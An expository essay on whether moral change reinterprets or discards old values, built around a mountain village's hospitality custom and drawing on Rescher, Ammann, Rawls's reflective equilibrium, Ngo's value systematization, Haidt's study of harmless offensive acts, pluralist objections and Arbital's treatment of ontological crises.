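# Should moral change reinterpret old values or discard them?

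## What is the difference between reinterpreting a value and discarding it?

To reinterpret a value is to keep it but restate what it is about, while to discard it is to stop giving it any weight. A value here is something that a person or a society treats as worth caring about for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. Reinterpreting and discarding are both forms of moral change, which is change in what a person or a society holds to be good or bad, right or wrong. Moral change can happen within one life or slowly across generations, as when people's attitudes to marriage differ greatly from their grandparents'. Philosophers and social scientists study it under several names, including value change, moral revolution and moral progress, and the example they cite most often is the abolition of slavery. Much of their work is about why such changes happen or whether they are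 improvements, and the narrower question here is what happens to the old values.

### The village and its guests

Suppose the people of a mountain village value hospitality to travellers. They give a meal and a place by the fire to anyone who knocks after dark. They enjoy the news that travellers bring, but that is not why they take them in, and they would think worse of themselves if they stopped. They also reach verdicts, or judgements about particular cases. They think it was wrong to turn away the pedlar in the snow, shabby to let a lost boy sleep in the barn, and not wrong to send a drunken neighbour home to his own bed.

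Then war breaks out across the border and refugees arrive. The custom covers travellers, who stay a night or two and move on, but the refugees have nowhere to go. Some villagers conclude that hospitality doesn't apply to the refugees. Others ask what the pedlar and the boy had in common that the drunken neighbour lacked. They answer that both depended on the household at whose door they stood and had nobody else to turn to. So they propose to understand hospitality as the protection we owe to people who depend on us and have no other recourse.

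Their proposal is a redefinition, which states an old value in terms of an underlying dimension that is better defined than the old wording. An underlying dimension is a feature that varies by degree across cases and accounts for the old verdicts. In the village, it is how far a person depends on another's protection. The pedlar in the snow depends on it heavily, while a merchant with a full purse and an inn next door hardly does. Applying the redefined value to refugees, whom the old wording left out, is an extension. Redefinition and extension are the two steps of reinterpretation. Reinterpretation can weaken old claims as well as add new ones. The old custom gave the merchant the same right to a bed as any other traveller, but his claim is weak under the new definition, so the villagers have to give up that verdict or adjust the definition.

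Now suppose the village drops hospitality and relies on contracts. Anyone who can pay or find a guarantor gets a room, on terms that both sides accept. Some refugees may benefit, since a relief agency could rent half the houses. But a woman with no money and no guarantor gets nothing. The villagers have discarded hospitality because they no longer count her need as a reason to house her, even one that other reasons could outweigh. They have replaced hospitality with fair dealing, but a village that bolted its doors and adopted no new value would have discarded hospitality just as much.

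A village that regretfully turns refugees away in a famine, because it has too little grain for its own children, has not discarded a value. Two of its values conflict, and it has put one above the other on this occasion. *Value Change and Technological Design*, a paper on how engineers should deal with shifting values, makes the same distinction. It may be impossible to fully achieve both safety and sustainability in one design, which is a conflict at a given time, whereas value change is a difference in values between one time and another.

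### Changes that leave the value alone

People can hold the same values as their grandparents and behave quite differently, and the simplest reason is that they have learnt something. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), part of a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, describes a person who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box within reach because they believe it contains some. When the person discovers that the box is empty, they lose interest in it but still like chocolates. Similarly, villagers who get up at night to answer the door to travellers may stop when they hear that the warden of the pass now gives every traveller a free bed. If they start again on the day they learn that the warden's hut has burnt down, only their factual beliefs had changed.

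A sceptic could go further and treat every apparent change of value as another yellow box. Ammann considers a man who learns to love poetry. Perhaps he has merely found a new source of the pleasure he valued all along. Likewise, perhaps the villagers only ever wanted a bed for themselves when they travelled, and offered hospitality to get one. Because the definition of a value includes the clause "for its own sake", we can investigate this suspicion by asking whether a villager too old ever to travel again would still open the door. If most would, they valued hospitality as more than a way to secure a bed for themselves.

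Circumstances can also change while a value stays the same. If a landslide closes the road for thirty years, the villagers will lodge nobody, but they may be as hospitable as ever. Classifications differ on similar cases. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* describes one type of value change in which a value becomes relevant to a technology for which nobody had considered it. The example is wind turbines, whose effects on health became known only through long use. Under the definitions given above, this is new information relevant to health, which people already valued before anyone built a turbine.

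Behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether someone has discarded a value. As Ammann points out, someone who acts with a gun to his head may go against values he still holds. People can also keep up a practice they have privately stopped believing in. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, takes this point from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who calls it pluralistic ignorance. Each member of a group dislikes a norm but believes that all the others approve of it, and complies for fear of their disapproval. Bicchieri's example is female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where the practice was widespread but surveys found low support for it. In the same way, a village could go on lodging strangers for decades after every household had stopped caring about them.

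Values also differ from rules of conduct. In his part of Williams and Albert's encyclopedia entry *Values*, Robin Williams treats norms as rules for what particular people should do in given circumstances, and values as standards that are largely independent of the situation. One value can support many norms, and a single norm can draw on several values. If the village shortens a guest's stay from three nights to one, it has changed a norm but may value hospitality as much as before. To find out which standards a group holds, Williams advises observers to watch what people praise, reward, criticise and punish. This is good advice when people mean what they say, but under pluralistic ignorance they keep criticising breaches of a standard they no longer privately believe in. Whether the village has discarded hospitality can then have a different answer for the community than for each of its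 members.

### Rescher's list

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher published an early classification of value change in 1967. Nickel (2025) summarises it in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*: societies acquire and abandon values; values become more or less widespread among a society's members (redistribution); values rise or fall relative to others (rescaling); people expand a value to include new things (redeployment); and people change the scale they use to assess how well someone has lived up to a value (restandardization).

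| Kind of change | In the village | Reinterpretation, discarding or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The villagers come to value learning as well, and open a school | Neither |
| Abandonment | A stranger's need no longer counts as a reason to help | Discarding |
| Redistribution | Hospitality, once general, survives only on the upper farms | Neither for the village; discarding for any household that gave it up |
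| Rescaling | After a robbery, safety comes ahead of hospitality | Neither, while hospitality keeps some weight |
| Redeployment | The villagers apply hospitality to refugees | Extension, and so one step of reinterpretation |
| Restandardization | Straw and soup used to make a good host; now it takes a bed and a hot meal | Usually neither |

Redeployment is only half of reinterpretation, which also requires a reason for applying the value to the new case. The headman could announce that refugees count as travellers from now on without saying why. The refugees would get their beds, but the villagers would not know the reason, and when a runaway apprentice turned up the next month they would have to start the argument again. Restandardization usually concerns how much is enough. It starts to become redefinition when the new scale measures something else, as when people who used to rate a host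 by the size of the meal now rate him by whether the guest was safe until morning.

The list has no entry for redefinition itself, though later classifications include one. Van de Poel counts a change in the meaning or understanding of a value as a separate way a society's values can change, alongside the arrival of new values and changes in a value's importance or number of adherents. That category is wider than redefinition, because an understanding can also become vaguer.

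Redistribution can lead a society to discard a value even if none of its members does. Van de Poel reports the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values shift largely as one generation replaces another. Other studies have found adults changing their values after migration, education or a financial crisis. Where Inglehart's pattern holds, old villagers may value hospitality until they die, while their grandchildren never come to value it. A person can also drop a value without noticing. Nickel cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes as he grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, later lost them, and cannot recall any occasion when he gave them up.

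Some psychologists would deny that people ever abandon values. In Shalom Schwartz's theory, which van de Poel describes as probably the most influential in the field, all human beings share ten basic values and differ only in how they rank them. A follower of Schwartz would say that the contract village still holds whatever basic value lay behind hospitality but ranks it much lower. The disagreement is partly about what to call a value, since hospitality is far more specific than any of Schwartz's ten. But it has some practical importance, because a value can tip an evenly balanced choice if people rank it very low, but not if they give it no weight.

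### Ammann's three kinds

Ammann divides value change differently, into replacement, development and refinement. In replacement, a person exchanges one value for another on the same issue. In development, a person gains a new value without losing any, like her character Bob, who has always valued courage and comes to value compassion too. In refinement, a person adopts a more nuanced or elaborate version of a value they already hold. Another character, Clara, used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, but now thinks that it also rules out deceiving people with statements that are literally true.

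Values can also change through development, when people form values about something new to them. This is neither reinterpretation nor discarding, and it may be common. Nickel criticises the Simple Change Model, which assumes that most people in a society trade an old set of values for a new one, as when sexual freedom is said to have replaced chastity and fidelity. His counterexample is the early users of the internet, many of them teenagers, who came to care about open access in a setting so new that they had no earlier values about it. Anyone who asks only whether people reinterpreted or discarded their old values will miss such changes.

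Clara's refinement comes close to reinterpretation. One can redefine honesty by how far a speaker is trying to create false beliefs. This explains her old verdicts on lying and also covers statements that are true but misleading. But refinement also includes making a value more elaborate without finding any underlying dimension, as when a person adds a list of exceptions for white lies to her idea of honesty.

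Replacing a value looks like discarding it and then acquiring another, but Ammann's example shows how much this classification depends on how the change is described. Anna used to eat meat, changed her values about the moral standing of animals, and became a vegetarian. If she once thought animal suffering gave her no reason to avoid meat, and now thinks it does, she has replaced one value with another. But she could just as well have cared about suffering all her life and extended that concern from people to animals. Her diet changes in the same way in both cases, so to classify the change we need to know whether an earlier value kept its weight and whether that value is her reason for now rejecting meat.

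To decide whether reinterpretation changes a value or only reveals what people meant from the start, Ammann asks whether the change could have gone another way. Clara could have refined honesty into a concern with motive, so that a reluctant truth-teller would count for less than a willing one. Ammann grants that if only one outcome had been possible, it might be better to describe the change as a fixed, latent value unfolding. The villagers also had alternatives. They could have decided that hospitality was about keeping the peace between strangers, which would favour an armed deserter over a sick child, or about generosity, which would let the rich merchant keep his bed. Each reading fits most of what the village used to say about pedlars. Because past judgments limit the possible redefinitions but leave more than one open, reinterpretation is a real change of value, and people can have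 better or worse reasons for it.

### Progress, drift and two theses

Moral progress is moral change for the better, though philosophers disagree about what makes a change better. Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022) distinguishes it from improvements in the world that no moral agent brought about. For example, a run of mild winters would spare many travellers without making any villager a better host. Value drift is change in values that the earlier holder would not endorse as an improvement, even on reflection. Whether the contract village has drifted therefore depends on whether its hospitable founders would see the change as an improvement after hearing the whole case for contracts.

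One argument for reinterpretation is that it gives a more consistent morality than discarding does. The villagers who redefined hospitality can judge the pedlar, the lost boy and the refugee by a single consideration, and can explain why the drunken neighbour is different. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a related process systematization, in which someone comes to treat several earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one.

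The background to this thesis is an older disagreement between Isaiah Berlin and Ronald Dworkin, whom Melnyk (2021) contrasts in *An Interpretation of Value Change*. Berlin held that genuine values are many and often incompatible, so people sometimes have to give one up for another and suffer a real loss. Dworkin held that genuine values support each other, and that an apparent conflict is a sign that someone has misunderstood one of them. His procedure, in the version Melnyk takes from a later commentator, assumes that values do not conflict. When two of them seem to, one looks for a reinterpretation that would remove the conflict and adopts it if it fits one's earlier commitments about the value. For example, villagers torn between hospitality and the safety of their children might find that hospitality, properly understood, never required them to admit armed men.

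Melnyk sides with Dworkin because people who mistake a soluble problem for a tragic dilemma may sacrifice something they could have kept. She also concedes that Dworkin relies on shared practices, which sometimes don't exist yet or are themselves what needs to change. Berlin's side can add that the starting premise assumes much of what is in dispute, since reinterpreting hospitality during a famine doesn't produce more grain.

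The other thesis is that reinterpretation makes value drift easier to undo. Villagers who have reinterpreted hospitality still give weight to a stranger's need and remember their old verdicts about pedlars, so they can use both to argue against the new definition if it has led them astray. In the contract village, a critic can appeal to the refugee's need, but her neighbours no longer count it as a reason. There is also a case that reinterpretation makes drift harder to undo, because people may not notice it. People who openly discard a value at least know what they have discarded, but reinterpretation can proceed by small steps, each of which passes for a clarification, until "hospitality" means letting rooms at a fair price and nobody has noticed a loss.

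## How does redefining values make a morality more consistent, and at what cost?

A consistent morality treats like cases alike and never requires anyone to do two incompatible things at once. Few inherited moralities are consistent, because people built them over centuries, one case at a time. Redefining a value can help by giving people a feature to compare cases by. But they usually have to give up some old verdicts, and the more cases they want a single definition to cover, the more verdicts they are likely to lose.

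### From verdicts to a definition

To redefine hospitality, the villagers first collected their judgments about past guests. They then looked for a way in which the cases differed, settled on dependence, and redefined hospitality in terms of it. They checked the new definition against their old judgments before applying it to people the custom had never covered.

| Case | Old verdict | Dependence | What the redefined value implies |
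|---|---|---|---|
| The pedlar in the snow | Wrong to turn him away | High | The same |
| The lost boy | Shabby to leave him in the barn | High | The same |
| The drunken neighbour | Not wrong to send him home | Low | The same |
| The merchant with an inn next door | Wrong to turn him away | Low | Little wrong in sending him to the inn |
| The refugee family | None, since the custom covered only travellers | High | Wrong to turn them away |
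| The runaway apprentice | None | Unknown | It depends on whether he can safely go back |

Comparing similar cases that drew opposite verdicts helps to find a dimension. The pedlar and the drunken neighbour were both cold and both knocked after dark, so neither the cold nor the hour explains why only the pedlar had a claim to a bed. But the neighbour had his own bed across the street, which suggests that the dimension is dependence.

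The definition overturns only one of the four old verdicts, the merchant's. That is tolerable, and the villagers may be content to drop that verdict if they decide that they lodged rich merchants only out of habit. If the definition had also denied the lost boy his place by the fire, they would have had good reason to look for a different definition.

The gain is smaller in the apprentice's case. The villagers still don't know whether to take him in, but they know what they need to find out, such as whether his master beats him and whether his parents would have him back. Under the old wording, they could only have argued about whether a boy from the next valley counts as a traveller.

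### When two rules clash

Suppose the village also holds that a householder must keep danger away from his family. One night a wounded man knocks, and his enemies are an hour behind him. Hospitality requires the householder to let the man in, but the duty to his family requires him to keep the man out. As the villagers word them, neither rule comes in degrees or refers to the other, so the householder has no way to choose between them.

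The villagers could rank the rules so that family always comes first. That would settle every conflict, but some of them badly, because the slightest risk to the household would outweigh the certain death of someone at the door. They could instead make an exception for wounded men, but that wouldn't cover a woman who came with a fever. To decide by which claim is larger, they need a property that both claims have in varying degrees.

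Dependence can serve as this common measure. A householder must protect both his children and the pedlar for the same reason, which is that they depend on him and have nobody else. Because both rules now follow from one value, he can compare what each person stands to lose and who else could help them. He should let the pedlar in if the pursuers have never harmed anyone for sheltering a fugitive, but his children's claim is stronger if the pursuers burn down the houses of people who do. He may still misjudge the pursuers, but he knows which facts matter to his decision.

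*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023), an essay mainly about how the values of AI systems might become coherent, makes the same point about people who live by several moral rules. Ngo argues that until they systematize, the question of how to handle a conflict between two rules has no well-defined answer. A critic in the comments replied that such people hesitate when their rules conflict but still choose, so one could describe them as scoring each option by each rule and picking the highest total. Ngo answered that this only moves the problem, since the total depends on how many points each rule gets, and the choice is very sensitive to those numbers exactly where the rules clash. His example is the trolley problem. People approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a larger group towards one person but condemn pushing someone onto the tracks, even though they see no moral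 difference between using a lever and using their hands.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion (also on LessWrong as *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*), asked why a clash between values needs fixing at all. People could go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as they do all the time. But feelings vary with mood and company, so a householder could admit one wounded man on Monday and turn away another on Friday without being able to point to any difference between them. Someone who doesn't mind this has little use for consistency and won't be persuaded by the argument for redefining values.

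### Reflective equilibrium

The villagers' procedure is a small-scale version of reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed in 1971 in which people adjust their principles and verdicts until they fit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, used even more often than it is endorsed.

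Rawls starts from considered judgements, the verdicts people reach when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the outcome. The owner of the village's only inn, for example, is badly placed to judge whether his neighbours should lodge people for free. Rawls also lets people set aside verdicts they have little confidence in. Joseph Raz objected that weak confidence is no reason to exclude a judgement in advance. His objection matters for redefinition because under the old custom a villager may have felt vaguely uneasy about leaving refugees on the road, and a better definition might explain that unease and turn it into a firm verdict.

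People then look for principles that account for their judgements, and where the two conflict, they can revise either. In narrow reflective equilibrium, they match principles to their initial judgements and allow only minor corrections. Rawls preferred the wide version, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

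Considering so much guards against definitions that fit by accident. In the village, distance from home would fit the old verdicts better than dependence does, since it would account for all four, including the merchant's. But hardly anyone cares about distance itself. It matched the verdicts because people far from home usually have nowhere to go. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, argued that a principle should draw some of its support from theories that don't rest on the same verdicts, much as a scientific law, unlike a coincidence, coheres with other theories. Michael DePaul thought that examining enough further cases would work as well. For example, a girl whose father has thrown her out may be thirty yards from home, and if the villagers think it wrong to leave her outside, distance is the wrong dimension.

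Reflective equilibrium leaves open how much of the old morality must survive. Rawls treated even firm convictions as only "provisional fixed points", and DePaul describes a radical version in which a person may abandon their starting judgements in a moral conversion. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments more protection, but she too allows people to drop them when they have a reason. Still, Freivogel notes in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* a longstanding objection that the method ties people too closely to the views they began with. In principle, a villager could start from hospitality and end with contracts if he found the arguments convincing, so the method does not by itself favour reinterpreting values over discarding them.

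### Simplicity against conservatism

Ngo describes a similar trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning the preservation of one's existing values and goals. Systematizing values makes them simpler but usually preserves them less fully. He thinks people feel the strongest urge to systematize in morality, but rarely try to derive their tastes in food from a single principle.

Ngo draws a comparison with the history of science. Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity, which gives almost the same results for everyday speeds and weak gravity. Physicists therefore kept nearly all of Newton's successful predictions and also corrected his theory's small error about the orbit of Mercury. Ngo thinks utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total welfare, is similarly simple and powerful because it gives clear answers where earlier views were ill-defined.

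In the same discussion, one reader objected that nobody would call general relativity simpler than Newton's theory. Ngo conceded that it is hard to say in what sense relativity is simpler, and suggested comparing it with Newton's mechanics plus ad hoc adjustments for Mercury. He was also considering replacing simplicity with "well-foundedness", the ability to derive everything from a small set of premises. The comparison with an adjusted theory also works for the village. The redefined value takes longer to state than "give travellers a bed", but it is simpler than that rule plus separate clauses for refugees, runaways and each new group.

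Ngo's own definitions point to another weakness in the comparison. Physicists balance simplicity against data, and they could not have simply agreed to ignore Mercury's orbit. But people who systematize their values balance simplicity against values they already hold, which they can decide to overrule. Unless there are moral facts that people can discover independently, as some philosophers believe, no observation will settle whether to keep giving the merchant a bed or to keep the definition that denies him one.

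### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the balance between keeping old verdicts and answering new cases. Suppose the village scores its old list of rules, the redefined values and a fresh start from 0 to 1 on fit and coverage. Fit is how well an option reproduces the old verdicts, and coverage is how many new cases it gives a definite answer to. Coverage stands in for simplicity here because much of the appeal of a simple, broad value is that it reaches cases the old rules don't. The village gives fit a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and coverage a weight of 1 − w.

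| Morality | Fit | Coverage | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list of rules | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8w |
| Redefined values | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.2w |
| Fresh start | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.6w |

The fresh start and the redefined values tie when 1 − 0.6w = 0.7 + 0.2w, or w = 3/8. The redefined values and the old list tie when 0.7 + 0.2w = 0.2 + 0.8w, or w = 5/6. The fresh start therefore scores highest when w is below 3/8, the redefined values when w is between 3/8 and 5/6, and the old list when w is above 5/6. With equal weights, the old list scores 0.6, the redefined values 0.8 and the fresh start 0.7.

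Redefinition does well at intermediate weights because it loses a little fit but gains a lot of coverage. If it reproduced fewer of the old verdicts, it would be the best option over a smaller range of weights, and below a fit of 0.625 it would not be the best at any weight. Whether redefinition is worthwhile therefore depends on how many verdicts a particular definition overrides and how much people care about keeping them.

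Consistency doesn't determine what w should be, because a fresh start can also be fully consistent. The contract village applies one test to everyone, and it may well have fewer internal conflicts than the village that redefined hospitality. The case for redefinition also needs the premise that the old verdicts deserve real weight, but not so much that none of them may change.

Philosophers who model reflective equilibrium on computers have met the same problem. Beisbart, Betz and Brun built a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, in which a simulated reasoner alternately revises its commitments and its theory. According to DebateLab@KIT's project summary, the process balances three competing aims, called faithfulness, account and systematicity, and always reaches a stopping point. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tested the model and three variants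 and found that their behaviour depended crucially on details of the set-up, including the weights given to the three aims. It drew no general conclusion about how well they perform.

### What utilitarians give up

Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest case of systematization. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about welfare. This explains many of those intuitions, since cruelty, theft and neglect usually leave people worse off. But when an intuition conflicts with maximizing total welfare, utilitarians have to accept a conclusion that most people find wrong. A standard example is the sheriff who can stop a deadly riot only by hanging an innocent man. If the hanging would save more lives and had no worse effects later, a simple utilitarian has to approve of it. Ngo concludes that the theory appeals mainly to people who care far more about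 simplicity than about preserving their existing values.

One reader thought even this was too kind and called utilitarianism only an "attempted" systematization. The reader compared it to the theory that the world is an infinite jumble of random stuff, which is simpler than our best physics but has absurd implications. Utilitarians can reply that their critics trust the familiar verdicts too much. They can also point out, as Ngo does, that they normally follow ordinary rules of conduct rather than calculate the consequences of each act. In daily life they would therefore depart from common morality much less often than the sheriff example suggests.

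Systematization can also be less drastic. Ngo mentions people who extend their concern for themselves and those around them to a far wider circle, and people who combine many separate worries about harm to nature into environmentalism. He considers these changes more compatible with conservatism because they keep most of what the person cared about before.

Systematization can still end in discarding values. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is valuable only when it is useful, and starts lying whenever it helps. This person has lost honesty as a value, although the change began as an attempt to make sense of their values. A value that doesn't fit the system is also at risk. Ngo imagines an agent that unifies all but one of its values. The remaining value then looks disproportionately complicated, and the agent could simplify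 its values considerably by dropping it. The village might come to explain hospitality, childcare and almsgiving as protection for people who depend on others. Respect for the dead, who no longer depend on anyone's protection, would then seem odd, and the villagers might stop tending the graves even though nobody had argued against it.

### Harmless but offensive acts

*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) gives some idea of how many verdicts a morality of harm would override. The three psychologists used cases such as a broken promise to a dead mother to find out whether people everywhere confine morality to harm, rights and justice. Earlier research had left this unclear. Americans saw a rule in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar that widows must not eat fish as a mere convention, while local people saw it as a moral obligation. But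 the local people also believed that fish stimulates a widow's sexual appetite and leads her to offend her dead husband's spirit. They may have cared about harm just as the Americans did and differed only about the facts.

The researchers therefore wrote stories about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody:

- A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother to visit her grave every week, and then doesn't because he is busy.
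- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately where nobody can see them.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

Interviewers told the stories to 180 adults and 180 children aged 10 to 12 in Recife and Porto Alegre in Brazil and in Philadelphia, but only the adults heard the chicken story. In each city, half the people were of high socioeconomic status and half were of low status. The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the listener, and whether the actor should be stopped or punished. They also asked about two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do. Anyone who said one of the two customs was bad counted as judging the act universally wrong.

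| Adults | Stories judged universally wrong: low / high status | Stories that would bother them: low / high status |
|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70% / 26% | 61% / 50% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% / 29% | 63% / 44% |
| Philadelphia | 63% / 14% | 73% / 65% |

The high-status adults were university students. Those in Philadelphia were slightly more likely to be bothered by the acts than the low-status adults in Recife, but they judged 14% of the stories universally wrong, compared with 70% for the Recife group. The gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which the person said that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them. In those cases, the Philadelphia students judged 10% universally wrong, compared with 60% to 79% for the low-status groups.

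Haidt and colleagues then compared how often answers about harm and answers about being bothered matched universal condemnation. In the four most permissive groups (the three sets of students and the high-status Philadelphia children), answers about harm matched it in 66% of cases and answers about being bothered in 55%. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, answers about harm matched it in 56% of cases and answers about being bothered in 70%. The reasons people gave fit this pattern. Of the Philadelphia students' reasons, 59% concerned harm, rights or freedom of choice, compared with 16% among the city's low-status adults, who more often spoke of duty and respect or restated the rule.

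Haidt later summarized the study as finding much greater differences between social classes than between the two countries. This is true of the adults, but among the children, Brazil and the United States differed about as much as the classes did. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, all the low-status participants in Philadelphia were Black and all the high-status ones were White, and the researchers recruited adults differently in each city. Some adults also saw harm in the stories, naming a victim in 38% of cases, usually the actor himself. The filtered figures remove much of this last concern, and the study is good evidence that many people's morality extends beyond harm.

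The study is weaker evidence for Ngo's claim that many Westerners have arrived at a harm-centred morality by systematizing a wider set of intuitions, because the researchers interviewed each person only once. Children universally condemned 69% of the stories that both age groups heard, and adults 39%. The difference could mean that people systematize as they grow up, or that students absorb a more permissive morality from those around them.

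The results also show that how well a definition fits depends on whose verdicts count. A Philadelphia student who restated all of morality in terms of harm would have to give up very few verdicts about such stories, while the maids and gardeners in the Porto Alegre sample would have to give up most of theirs. When a society redefines its values, the people who propose the new definition may be those who have to give up the fewest of their own verdicts.

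### The pluralist objection

Pluralists hold that there are several basic values which no single measure can capture. They take the lost verdicts as a sign that systematizers have left something out. In 1930, W. D. Ross listed a number of basic duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude, making amends for wrongs and not injuring others. He didn't think they had a common source or a fixed order of importance. If breaking a promise would do very slightly more good than keeping it, he thought we should still keep it, and he considered it more important for a theory to fit such convictions than to be simple. Ross would also reject the old list's low coverage score in the invented example, because a sensible person can often see what to do in a new case by considering which duties bear on it, without a formula.

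Berlin objected that redefinition can hide a loss. He accepted that it may be right to sacrifice some liberty for equality, but he thought it was confused to say that we thereby gain another kind of liberty. Suppose the householder leaves the wounded man outside because the pursuers would burn the house down. Under the redefined value, he did what protection required. Berlin would want him to say that he was right to protect his children and that he failed the man at his door.

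Bernard Williams questioned the demand for consistency. Someone who discovers that two of their beliefs can't both be true has reason to doubt at least one of them, but someone who discovers that they can't carry out two duties has no such reason to doubt either duty, and may regret the one they don't carry out or have to make amends for it. If Williams is right, we should be careful about applying the standards of physics to ethics. Newton's theory conflicted with Mercury's orbit because something in the theory was wrong, but the householder's duties may conflict only because he is in a terrible position.

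Redefining hospitality can meet part of this objection. Because dependence varies by degree, the losing claim still counts, so the householder can acknowledge how much the wounded man needed him and go out to look for him at dawn. But a shared measure of dependence can't capture a different kind of consideration. If the householder had also promised the man shelter, breaking that promise would be a wrong in itself, however much or little the man depended on him. The pluralist objection is therefore much stronger against reducing all values to one than against redefining hospitality and leaving promises alone.

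Extending a value can also create new conflicts. In *Moral change*, Heng (2024) criticises philosophers who picture moral history as people solving moral problems by applying liberal values. She argues that acting on some values means neglecting or sacrificing others, which produces predicaments that the people solving the problems don't usually anticipate. Once the village recognises that refugees have a claim to its grain, the same store must meet many more claims. The village may treat like cases alike more consistently but face hard choices more often.

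### Motives for simplifying

Wei Dai suspected that people want a simple morality partly for reasons that have little to do with getting morality right. People who want to reason explicitly about their values have to put them into words, and they can only handle so many at once. Moral philosophers may compete for status by offering theories that are simple and agree with common intuitions. Other people want to show that they hold the locally approved values, which is easier if those values are few and easy to recognise. Finally, a preference for simplicity works very well for beliefs, and people may extend it to values, where it may make no sense.

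The need for explicit reasoning is reasonable, since a village council can't apply a standard that nobody can state. The other suspicions are good reasons to discount the popularity of simple theories, but they don't show that any particular redefinition is wrong. If dependence explains the verdicts about the pedlar and the boy, it does so regardless of what the headman hoped to gain by suggesting it.

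Another commenter thought the urge to systematize was largely a habit of modern, educated Westerners, and quoted Haidt's recollections of interviewing people outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia. When he asked them why it was wrong to do such a thing to a chicken, they often paused for a long time and stared at him in disbelief. The same commenter quoted the writer David Chapman, who argues that genuine traditions don't rest on a chain of reasons, and that people who supply one to defend a tradition turn it into something modern. If so, the villagers lose something even when they keep all their verdicts, because they now have to defend a custom that they once followed without thinking.

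The critic who had raised the point about conflicting rules also doubted that a clear-headed person would ever systematize their values. Someone who values several things for their own sake can use a simpler value that generates them all as a shortcut, while still caring about the originals. The critic argued that people who come to care about the shortcut itself have forgotten what it was for, which is a form of value drift. Ngo replied that systematizing changes the original values. Before Darwin, people had a vague, partly theological notion that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, and afterwards they realised that it had never made proper sense. Similarly, a villager who has understood why travellers mattered can hardly go back to caring about travellers as such.

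Jan Kulveit, in the same discussion, doubted that people have any special process of systematization. He described the mind as having models at every level of abstraction that constantly adjust to those above and below them, and he thought high-sounding principles were often just words that resonate with what people already feel. Many self-described hardcore utilitarians seemed to him to have a somewhat confused verbal part that conflicts with other parts of the mind and sometimes suppresses them. If he is right, these utilitarians have overridden their old moral judgments in theory but still feel drawn to them.

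Ngo agreed that much low-level adjustment works this way. But some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, and he thought a process common to everyone could not explain why. He thinks it is undesirable to fully systematize or fully conserve one's values, and that finding the right amount of systematization, if there is one, will require a theory of cognition and morality that we don't yet have.

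## What should happen to a value whose object turns out not to exist as imagined?

When the villagers redefined hospitality, nobody doubted that travellers existed or that they could freeze to death. Other values rest on a picture of the world that may be wrong. People have prized immortal souls, the favour of a god and a will that physical causes cannot affect, and many of them later stopped believing in these things. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values refer to something that its new picture of the world does not contain (an ontology is the set of things a picture of the world contains). It can attach the old value to something in the new picture or drop it. Which is more sensible depends a good deal on whether the object turned out to consist of something unexpected or not to exist at all.

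### Warmth and moving particles

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI, recommends keeping the value by default. A utility function assigns each possible state of the world a number for how much an agent values it. Rescuing one means carrying it over to a new theory of what things are made of.

The article's example is an imaginary people who value warmth for its own sake. They would not settle for feeling warm in a cold world, much as we want our friends to be happy and not just to seem so. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. These people picture particles colliding faster and faster, and are unmoved. Some despair and conclude that heat does not exist, that there are only particles without any temperature, and that their sensation of warmth has always been an illusion.

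On Arbital's view, the people who despair have confused a finding of physics, that heat consists of moving particles, with a claim about value, that warmth is worth caring about only if it has no parts. They can reject the claim about value without disputing any physics. Bathwater is as hot as it ever was, so those who loved warmth still have what they loved, and they should feel about the particles' motion as they felt about the warmth. If the feeling doesn't come by itself, they can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine the particles.

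Heat can seem to lose its value when people learn that it is only moving particles, because human emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth is a simple quality. We learn about particles only later. Nobody is upset to hear that a sock is just threads, because they can see how threads make up a sock. It is harder to see how motion makes up heat, and nobody can yet picture how firing neurons make up happiness. Arbital's main concern is values like happiness, moral responsibility and rightness. People worry that happiness is pointless if it is only neurons firing, and Arbital argues that they are making the same mistake as the people who despaired of heat.

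The rule is harder to follow when an old word covered several things. Suppose these people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and of a fireplace as the same warmth. They would discover that only the fireplace's heat comes from fast-moving particles. They could go on valuing both, or the discovery could change how they feel about chillies. The villagers faced the same kind of choice over what hospitality was about.

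One reader of the article objected that felt heat is basic because it is part of how we naturally experience the world, while moving particles are only a model. If people valued the sensation, physics would not affect their value. But in the example they want the world itself to be warm, and many real values are like this. Parents, for instance, want their daughter to be happy, not just to feel good when they think of her.

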